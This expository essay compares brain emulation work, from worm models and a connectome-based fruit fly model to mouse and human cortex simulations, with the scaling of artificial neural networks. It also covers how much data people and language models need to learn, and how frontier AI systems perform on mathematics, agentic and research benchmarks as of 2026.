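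Another team trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms instead of modelling the biology. Given a worm's recent neural activity, the networks could predict its activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Doubling the training data divided the error by about 1.57, so five doublings, or around 30 times as much data, would divide it by about 9.5 (1.57⁵). That would be enough to predict about two minutes, nine times as far as the basic 20 steps, but would require recording roughly 8,400 worms. These networks could be useful for testing other models, but they do not copy the worm's nervous system.

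### A fly with identical neurons

The fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, but a very simple model has done surprisingly well with it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from a female fly. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron with the same settings:

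T dv/dt = g − (v − V_rest)

τ dg/dt = −g

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is −52 millivolts, and g is the input that the neuron has recently received. The voltage responds over T = 20 milliseconds, while the input fades over τ = 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes and v returns to −52. Each spike from another neuron changes g by

w = ± (number of synapses) × 0.275 millivolts

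The sign is positive if the sending neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them. Software predicts this by identifying the neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues took the other settings from earlier studies and tuned only the 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9, a motor neuron used in feeding, to about 80% of its maximum rate.

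Suppose neuron A has 100 excitatory synapses on neuron B. One spike from A raises B's synaptic input, g, by 27.5 millivolts, but this input fades quickly, and B's voltage peaks only about 4.3 millivolts above rest, short of the 7 millivolts it needs to fire. If A spikes again ten milliseconds later, the effects add up and B fires. With 162 synapses, a single spike would be enough.

To check whether the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights at random. Activating the sugar neurons at 100 spikes a second made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real weights, but in only 1 of 100 with shuffled weights. This is strong evidence that the model's response comes from the fly's wiring, since everything else stayed the same.

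The model also predicted things researchers had not known. It suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to salt, would discourage feeding. Shiu and colleagues confirmed this by activating the neurons in living flies. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, one group of touch neurons has 78 synapses on an important cell. The model predicted that the group would not activate the cell strongly despite these connections, and recordings from flies showed the same result.

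### What the 95% measures

News reports often make a much stronger claim about the fly model's accuracy. Human Progress, for example, repeats a statement that it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure probably comes from one experiment in the paper. Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, in both the model and living flies, and checked whether the fly extended its rostrum, the largest part of its proboscis.

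| | Fly extended its rostrum | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types have nothing to do with feeding, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87%. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of the 14 types that did cause extension, with one false alarm.

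Shiu and colleagues report 91% accuracy across all 164 predictions they could test, or 84% if this experiment is excluded. All of these predictions concern feeding and grooming, which are short, largely automatic responses. This is good evidence that wiring explains much of how these circuits work, but it doesn't show that the model would predict the rest of a fly's behaviour as accurately.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something activates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model therefore failed to identify the role of a cell type called Phantom, which probably works by quietening another inhibitory neuron. It also failed to identify the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides. Some of its successes depend on the assumption that glutamate, a transmitter that can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, is always inhibitory. When Shiu and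 colleagues made glutamate excitatory in the model, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-positive rate in the rostrum experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, announced that it had connected the model to a simulated body. In a video, the virtual fly walks to some food, stops to clean dust from its antennae and starts to eat. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

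Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) later gave a much more cautious account of what the brain model contributes. The program activates taste neurons when the fly touches food and touch neurons when dust collects on it. It runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds, then the body for 15 milliseconds, and repeats. A few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, control turning, walking speed and grooming. A motor neuron controls feeding.

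Separate programs, which the developers trained to imitate real flies, turn the brain model's signals into leg movements. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals. The company also chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. It describes the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative" because that activity hardly influences what the simulated fly does.

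The copied wiring helps determine when the fly turns, cleans itself or eats, but not how it moves its legs. The model also lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so it falls well short of the minimum for an emulation. Eon warns that the result doesn't prove structure alone can produce the fly's full range of behaviour.

### Flies that play video games

A newer connectome could let modellers replace some of those substitutes. As the technology newsletter Popular AI reports in *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026), researchers at the Janelia Research Campus, Google and two British institutions have mapped the whole central nervous system of an adult male fly. The map covers about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains circuits for moving the legs and wings. The complete list of connections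 is a 1.1-gigabyte file that anyone can download.

People soon published videos in which the fly's brain seemed to play Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music. Mineault looked at the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a complete loop from the senses to movement. The Beat Saber fly's creator said the fly had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others. It made little use of what it saw, so it had largely memorised the movements.

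Other developers trained a flexible program to turn the connectome's activity into moves in the game. A powerful enough program can learn to play even when the connectome contributes little. Some also used backpropagation to change the connectome's own weights, which turns it into an ordinary artificial network that started with a fly's wiring. Mineault calls these projects cool but says that in them "the connectome is beside the point". He is happy to see people take an interest in the science, and thinks a full loop through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

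A good way to check a demonstration is to replace the real wiring with scrambled wiring, retrain everything else and compare the scores. In the fairest version, each neuron keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing connections but gets different partners. Popular AI describes an October 2026 preprint that made this comparison with the male fly's connectome. The real wiring beat the scrambled versions on two artificial cognitive tasks. Another study found no consistent advantage for real fly wiring on hashing (turning data into short codes). So fly wiring may be a useful starting point for some artificial networks, but a network that does well on these tasks doesn't necessarily behave like a fly.

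### A cubic millimetre of mouse

In mice, the largest densely mapped volume is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and software has detected 523 million synapses in it, but people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2% to 3% of the brain. Many of the fibres in such a block come from neurons outside it, so even a perfect map of the block would not show the source of much of its input.

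Modellers who want to simulate a larger piece of the mouse brain therefore have to generate the wiring. SciTechDaily reports that the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model has nearly ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, and it represents the neurons' branches as well as their cell bodies. The team built it from databases of cell types and of connections between brain regions. These databases record what kinds of cells a region contains and which other regions it connects to, but not which individual neurons connect, so the model's wiring is not that of any actual mouse.

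This may not matter for studying how seizures spread, one of the team's intended uses, if the spread depends mostly on typical connections. It is a serious problem for emulation, because the model would lack whatever a particular mouse had learned.

SciTechDaily compares watching the model to "watching biology in real time" but doesn't give its running speed. Fugaku's peak of about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second would allow about 40 billion per neuron each second, which in theory might be enough to run the model in real time. Moving data would slow it down.

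Researchers can also model part of a mouse's brain without a wiring diagram. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an AI model from Stanford Medicine and its collaborators, trained on large amounts of recorded brain activity, that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. Scientists can use such a "digital twin" to try out experiments on a computer, but it can predict a neuron's response without reproducing the connections that cause it.

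### Networks the size of a human cortex

The largest piece of human brain mapped this way is about one cubic millimetre of the temporal cortex. Researchers identified about 16,000 cells in it and fully proofread 104 of the neurons. Human-scale simulations, such as the Fudan University model, must therefore use wiring that is almost all invented.

A group led by Markus Diesmann at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has shown that a network of spiking neurons on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, can match the size of the human cerebral cortex. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, gives this size as 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, though other counts put the cortex nearer 16 billion neurons. The group now plans to combine models of smaller brain regions into one simulation.

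Thomas Nowotny, of the University of Sussex, objects that simulations of this kind match a brain in size but do not simulate the brain. He is clearly right about emulation. If someone swapped the connections of a million pairs of neurons in the Jülich network and kept the totals the same, the network would still match the cortex in size. Nobody could say whether the change had made it more or less like a person's brain, because no human connectome exists to compare it with.

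Diesmann justifies the work by arguing that large networks can do things that small ones can't. He could be right even if the wiring is only roughly realistic. A small model lacks most of the input that a neuron would get from the rest of the brain, so the modellers have to make up a substitute. A full-sized network can supply that input itself, which makes it a better tool for studying activity that involves many regions, such as for testing a theory about brain waves.

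Stanford University is trying a third approach. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the university plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours per person, and train an AI model on them. The scientists will use functional MRI, which measures blood flow and oxygen, and magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that active neurons produce. The article notes doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it would be to science.

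Neither kind of scan can pick out individual neurons or spikes. Each measurement combines the activity of many cells, and very different patterns of firing could produce the same total. A model built from these scans might predict how a person's brain will respond to a film or a task, which doctors might find valuable. But like a language model trained on a diary, it would have too little information to determine the brain that produced the data. More hours of scanning would improve its predictions but would not reveal individual synapses.

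### The missing data

Computing power is not the main reason there is still no faithful emulation of a worm or a fly. An ordinary computer can run a worm model. Simulating one second of Shiu's fly model takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, which is slow but usable. For mammals, memory and the links between chips become serious obstacles, but Zanichelli and colleagues think the shortage of data is the more fundamental problem.

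Some of the missing information is molecular. Electron microscope images show little about which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels are in a membrane, and these affect how strongly one neuron influences another. Gap junctions are also hard to see, so the fly model leaves them out. Expansion microscopy could help, because the swollen tissue keeps its proteins and researchers can label them.

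Modellers also need recordings and a connectome from the same animal, since two animals' brains differ, but such pairs are extremely rare. Even a perfect recording of normal activity may not show how strong the synapses are. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together, and neuron C fires whenever they do. The recording would look the same whether A has a strong effect on C and B a weak one, or the other way round. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by activating A alone, which is why Zanichelli and colleagues want experiments that systematically switch neurons on and off.

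Modelling how a brain learns requires still more data, because a scan of a dead brain shows its synapses at one moment and not the rules by which they change. Recordings of living animals usually last minutes or hours, at most about a hundredth of the animal's life.

With enough time and money, researchers could probably get much of this in small animals. Mice and people are harder because light penetrates only about 750 micrometres into living tissue with current techniques, according to Asterisk, so researchers can't film a whole mouse brain as they can a worm's. Technicians can slice fixed tissue and take years to image the slices, so a complete human connectome is conceivable even though it may never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain.

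The only remaining way to emulate a human brain is to work out what each neuron does from its shape, molecules and connections. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning how to do this in worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, where researchers can measure both structure and activity, and then applying the method to mammals.

The fly model gives some reason for optimism because it made good predictions from little more than synapse counts and predicted transmitters. But feeding and grooming depend mostly on wiring that is similar from fly to fly. Mineault notes that learning accounts for much more of what the mammalian cortex does. Someone's knowledge of French, for example, may depend on small differences in synaptic strength that a count of synapses would miss.

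Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging whether an emulation has succeeded. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate disturbances, as well as ordinary brain activity. In a demanding test, researchers would activate each of a worm's neurons and record how the worm responds, then give modellers only a scan of that worm's nervous system and ask them to predict the results. The modellers couldn't adjust the synapses to fit the recordings because they would never see them. Nobody can yet make such predictions reliably, even for a worm with 302 neurons.

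## Making artificial neural networks larger, and how they compare with people

Developers can train an artificial network without measuring a brain. They need data, chips and a design that keeps improving as they add more of both. As a language model gets more parameters, training text and computation, its errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve. Supporters of this route extend the curve and expect a large enough network to reach human ability, even if nobody ever emulates a worm's nervous system.

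### The scaling law

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with roughly 1.3 tokens to an English word. After each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A p of 1 gives a loss of 0, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6.

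Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as it trains on more text.

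Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller one trained on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that both should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

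The advice has lasted better than the constants in the formula. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again:

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published in 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected in 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

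The original fit implied that the best model is trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, and their two other methods supported that figure. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens, and their fitting software had stopped before finding the best values. The corrected constants give about 20 tokens per parameter.

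*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio hardly depends on the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal. With the corrected constants, a hundred times as much computation lowers the best ratio by only about 11%. But the rule ignores the cost of running the model after training. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run.

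The corrected formula gives these results for Gopher, Chinchilla and an imaginary model ten times as large as Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much text:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0503 | 0.1321 | 1.9996 | 13.5% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 | 13.9% |
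| Imaginary model | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 | 15.2% |

The last column is e^(−loss), the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens that come next. Even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. Gopher's shortage of training text adds more to its loss than Chinchilla's smaller size adds to Chinchilla's. The imaginary model needs a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla, and it removes 56% of the loss that separates Chinchilla from a perfect model.

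Figures for very large models are extrapolations, and the formula is not especially good at extrapolating. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens between the models used to fit it and the models it predicts.

### From lower error to particular abilities

The formula has no term for arithmetic, French or law. It puts Chinchilla's typical probability for the right token at 13.9%, only slightly above Gopher's 13.5%. Nobody could have calculated from this difference how much better Chinchilla would do on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, where it averaged 67.5%, over seven percentage points more than Gopher.

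The loss is an average over all text, and an important ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in a million depends on solving a certain kind of equation. A model that learns the method might raise the probability it assigns to those tokens from 1% to 90%. Its average loss would fall by 0.0000045, which is far too small to see on the curve.

Abilities can also seem to arrive suddenly. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggests that artificial networks have passed a series of thresholds as they have grown. Steady improvement at the individual steps of a task can produce this effect. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 60% of the time, and an observer who saw only the finished work might think the model had acquired a new skill.

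The falling loss is well documented, but the expectation that every human ability will emerge as loss falls is a generalisation from earlier models. It has held well so far, but it also assumes that developers can find enough text. Another hundredfold increase in computation beyond the imaginary model would require about 140 trillion tokens. In a panel discussion recorded by CBMM (2023), a research centre at MIT, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, compared the internet to the coal and oil that happened to be in the ground for the Industrial Revolution.

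### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Since 2024, developers have put much of their extra computation into methods that the 2022 formula doesn't cover, such as reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to correct ones. Nobody has to supply a worked solution, so the model can in principle find methods that are not in its training text. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

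Developers also let models compute for longer before they answer. A model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning, find a mistake and start again, or it can make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts will succeed. Something still has to pick out the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for a theorem, but marketing plans have no equivalent check.

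OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, made both methods popular. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The timing is roughly consistent with these methods contributing to the faster growth, but doesn't show how much of it came from them.

### Comparing parameters with synapses

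Hinton thinks that large networks may already learn better than brains do. In a television interview quoted by Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person. He inferred that the chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports Hinton's estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4 knew "hundreds of times more" than any one human. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says that GPT-4 probably had about 1.8 trillion parameters, and describes it as puzzling that a network of that size holds so many facts.

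Networks train on far more text than people read, which explains much of the puzzle. Even a very good learner can't know the population of a town it has never read about. *Hostages* (2026) estimates that a person meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, while the largest networks train on about 10¹³ words or tokens, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. If a network stores 500 times as much knowledge as a person, it has learned between a twentieth and a two-hundredth as much per word. This comparison slightly understates how efficiently the network learns, because much of its text repeats facts it has already learned.

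A shortage of connections probably does not limit how many facts a person knows. Wolfram says that a network can remember a few times as many tokens as it has weights. By that measure, a network with several hundred million weights could remember every word that a person encounters by adulthood. The brain has over 100,000 times as many synapses, so people evidently use most of them for something else.

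Synapses and parameters are also different units. A synapse in the hippocampus has about 26 distinguishable strengths, equivalent to 4.7 bits, according to research cited in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025). If every synapse stored this much, 100 trillion of them could hold about 59 terabytes. A trillion parameters at the usual 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes. Comparing storage instead of counts reduces the gap from a factor of 100 to about 30, although neither figure measures how much useful information the brain or the network holds.

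The number of synapses is uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the neocortex alone has about 164 trillion. If the whole brain has 1,000 trillion, the top of the usual range, the gap in storage would be about 300-fold.

Much of the brain keeps the body running and controls movement. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) suggests that the part needed for a mind may be a tenth of the whole or less. It notes that the cerebellum contributes little to thought despite its many neurons, and that people born with only one cerebral hemisphere can function normally. The argument is weaker for synapses than for neurons, because the cerebellum's granule cells have few synapses each and the neocortex has a large share of the total. Leaving out one hemisphere only halves the cortex.

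Parameters and synapses also do different amounts of computation. A transformer applies the same parameters to every token in a passage. A brain can't reuse its synapses in this way, so the visual cortex needs separate cells to detect the same kind of edge in different parts of the scene. But a synapse can also do more than a parameter, because its effect can depend on its timing, on nearby chemicals and on its neighbours along the dendrite. The ratio of synapses to parameters is therefore no reliable measure of how far a network is from a brain.

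Hinton's comparison is more useful for showing how differently brains and language models are placed to learn. In a conversation published by AIhub, he estimates that a person's eyes fixate about 10 billion times in a lifetime. If each fixation is one training example, the brain has 10,000 synapses per example. If each token is one example, Chinchilla had 20 examples per parameter. The brain has many connections for its limited experience, while a language model has to fit a lot of data into relatively few connections. Each may be good at learning in its own situation, and a network that is better at storing many facts in few weights could still be much worse at learning from a few examples.

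### How much text people and networks need

Estimates of how many words people hear and read vary several-fold, but all are far below the number large models are trained on. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, gives an upper bound of 30 to 40 million words by age three. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses a figure of about 350 million by college age. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) lists training sets for several well-known models.

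| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Child aged 3 | up to 40 million |
| Student of college age | about 350 million |
| BERT, a language model from 2018 | about 3.5 billion |
| Person who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years | 10.5 billion |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b, a small model from 2024 | about 9 trillion |

A child who hears 30,000 words a day would need over 800,000 years to hear as many words as the last model had tokens.

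*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined two small models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. After training on about 300 billion tokens, the better model was right 80.5% of the time. Its training text contained over two thousand times as many words as a child encounters by age 13.

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters, the winning models beat ones trained on trillions of words, including Meta's Llama 2. Participants in the main tracks could use 10 million or 100 million words, about 56% of them from speech such as conversations and film subtitles, and could train on the same text repeatedly. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition received 31 papers and scored the models on grammar,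 language understanding and how they generalise.

The winners improved the design of the network. Many other teams tried ordering the text helpfully, for example from simple to difficult, but mostly gained little. Frank notes that parents don't usually fine-tune their language to a child's level, so hearing easy sentences first may not be why children learn quickly.

The BabyLM results weaken the claim that networks need thousands of times more text than children to learn grammar, but they do much less to explain how people acquire the rest of what they know. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) describes research which found that models learn a lot of grammar and word meaning from 10 to 100 million words but need far more text to acquire common sense and knowledge of the world.

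Frank's study suggests that children also learn differently. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, collected at three or more ages for each child, to model the chance that a child says a given word. In the model, the odds rise with age raised to the power κ (kappa), which would be 1 if children simply accumulated experience at a steady rate. The fitted values were between 10.6 and 13.3.

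If a child has a 25% chance of saying a word at 20 months, then at 22 months, when the child is 10% older, the chance is 27% with κ at 1 but 48% with κ at 10.6. As children get older, they need fewer encounters to learn each new word. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler might hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day.

Frank then trained GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children. Its κ values clustered around 1, so it showed no such acceleration. The children's memory and processing speed were improving as they grew, which has no clear equivalent in ordinary training. They could also use words and grammar they already knew to work out new ones, an ability models seem to develop only with far more data. The result is limited because parents' reports measure what a child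 can pronounce as well as what the child knows, and because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards.

### What evolution and the senses contribute

Some of the difference may come from evolution. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) argues that children search only a limited set of possible grammars, so they never consider most of the rules that would fit what they hear. An artificial network has to rule out many more possibilities.

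In the CBMM discussion, Hinton says that people used to compare an MIT undergraduate, who brings years of knowledge to a new task, with a network that started from nothing. He says the difference in how many examples they need is much smaller when the undergraduate is compared with a trained language model. Such a model can often follow a new rule after seeing two or three examples in its instructions. On this view, the initial training stands in for both evolution and childhood, so it is not surprising that it takes a lot of text.

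The size of the human genome limits how much evolution can explain. The genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses one by one. Evolution must have supplied something more compact, such as a wiring plan, rules for changing synapses and a tendency to pay attention to faces and voices. Over hundreds of millions of years, evolution therefore produced a good way to learn, but each child still has to do the learning. AI developers could reasonably hope to find a better way to learn too, which is different from using a larger training set.

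Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, at least as much as the text used to train a large language model. Measured in bytes, children therefore look less efficient at learning than they do when only words are counted. But much of this visual data is repetitive, because a scene often changes little from one second to the next, and children who are born blind also learn to talk. Vision therefore probably explains more about how children learn physical facts, such as that cups fall, than about how they learn grammar.

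### Where the strongest systems stand

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that was meant to stay hard for years and whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) explains that Epoch later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set, with 43 problems in this tier. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Very few mathematicians could match this across so many fields, though the test does not cover deciding which problems are worth solving.

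ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well a system copes with something new. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a score of 0.5% for the best model at the launch in March 2026. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

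Both scores come from the same model on the same day. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, so its lower score is better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's working text during a long game. Its higher score is arguably better evidence of what a machine can do, since people can remember earlier moves when they play. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

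METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be before they start to fail. Skilled people do the tasks first, and their times indicate the length of each one. METR then fits a curve to a model's results, roughly of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how fast success falls with length. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the 50% horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, METR gives at least 16 hours.

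The horizon is much shorter if the system has to be reliable. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.6, which means that success declines very gradually as tasks get longer. The model would fail one in five half-hour tasks and still complete over 40% of tasks that take a person eight hours. That might suit a programmer who checks the results very well, but an airline could not use it to plan maintenance.

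METR's tasks are mostly in software and have clear measures of success, so a 16-hour horizon does not mean a system can do any job for two working days. METR also says, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the leading systems have reached that limit.

Research without a known answer is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and later models may do better, but the test is close to what a research supervisor would want to know, and the agents did much worse than one would expect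 from the mathematics scores.

AI models have quickly become better at using computers. In OSWorld, a 2024 test of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop, such as editing a spreadsheet, people completed about 72% and the best model about 12%. By early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were reporting that their own models scored close to the human figure. Most of these tasks are short, and the companies' figures are not independent.

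None of the tests above measures physical work. No robot on sale can do the ordinary job of a plumber or a hospital nurse, and Wolfram lists control of humanoid robots among the things still to come.

Benchmark scores can also mislead because test questions leak into training data. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard programming test. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Similar progress on many tests, which the leading systems have shown, is therefore stronger evidence than high scores on one.

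### Which kinds of rivalry machines have achieved

Energy is the hardest part of the comparison to assess. No leading model runs on 20 watts, as the brain does, but a data centre serves many people at once, and a model writes much faster than a person. Suppose that eight Blackwell Ultra chips, which draw about 11 kilowatts, serve 200 users simultaneously. Each user's share is about 56 watts. If the model writes a page in 30 seconds, the page takes about 1,700 joules. A person who needs half an hour uses 36,000 joules in the brain alone. A machine could therefore use more power than a brain but less energy for the same piece of work. The number of users is invented, and the calculation leaves out training, which takes megawatts for months.

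| Way of rivalling a person | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Solving self-contained problems with checkable answers | met in mathematics, at far above the median person's level |
| Doing long tasks in software | met for many tasks, but not reliably |
| Doing open-ended research | unmet in the one small test by Kirgis and colleagues |
| Doing physical work | unmet |
| Learning grammar from a child's amount of text | partly met |
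| Learning most other things from as little experience as a person needs | unmet from a standing start, closer for trained models given a few examples |
| Keeping what it learns on the job | unmet where the weights stay fixed |
| Running on 20 watts | unmet |
| Using no more energy for the same finished work | unmeasured |

Genewein and colleagues set the standard for AGI at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The strongest systems are close to that standard, and may have passed it, on tasks that take minutes or hours. The evidence is much weaker for work that takes months, partly because hardly anyone has tested systems on it.

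### Whether language models lead to human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun still thinks large language models will not lead to human intelligence, and calls them "not a viable path" in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He argues that text captures little of the world and that an intelligent system has to learn how its actions change the world, as animals do. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, made a similar argument in the CBMM discussion. He said that correlations are enough for making predictions, but that a system needs to know causes to change things, and must be able to carry out experiments to learn them.

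Some of LeCun's more specific claims have turned out to be wrong. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it, because nobody bothers to write this down. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year.

He also argued that errors must build up. If each token has a chance e of taking an answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Models now often produce correct answers after generating far more than 10,000 tokens. The formula assumes that a wrong step is permanent, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can find its mistake and go back.

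The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that networks trained on examples are unreliable when a problem differs from those examples, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. His March 2022 essay was titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 are hard to reconcile with any general limit on deep learning's progress. He could reply that the best systems also write and run programs and use proof checkers, which are the kind of symbolic tools he recommended. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived*. His objection is reasonable, given how the systems perform on research and how often they fail at long tasks.

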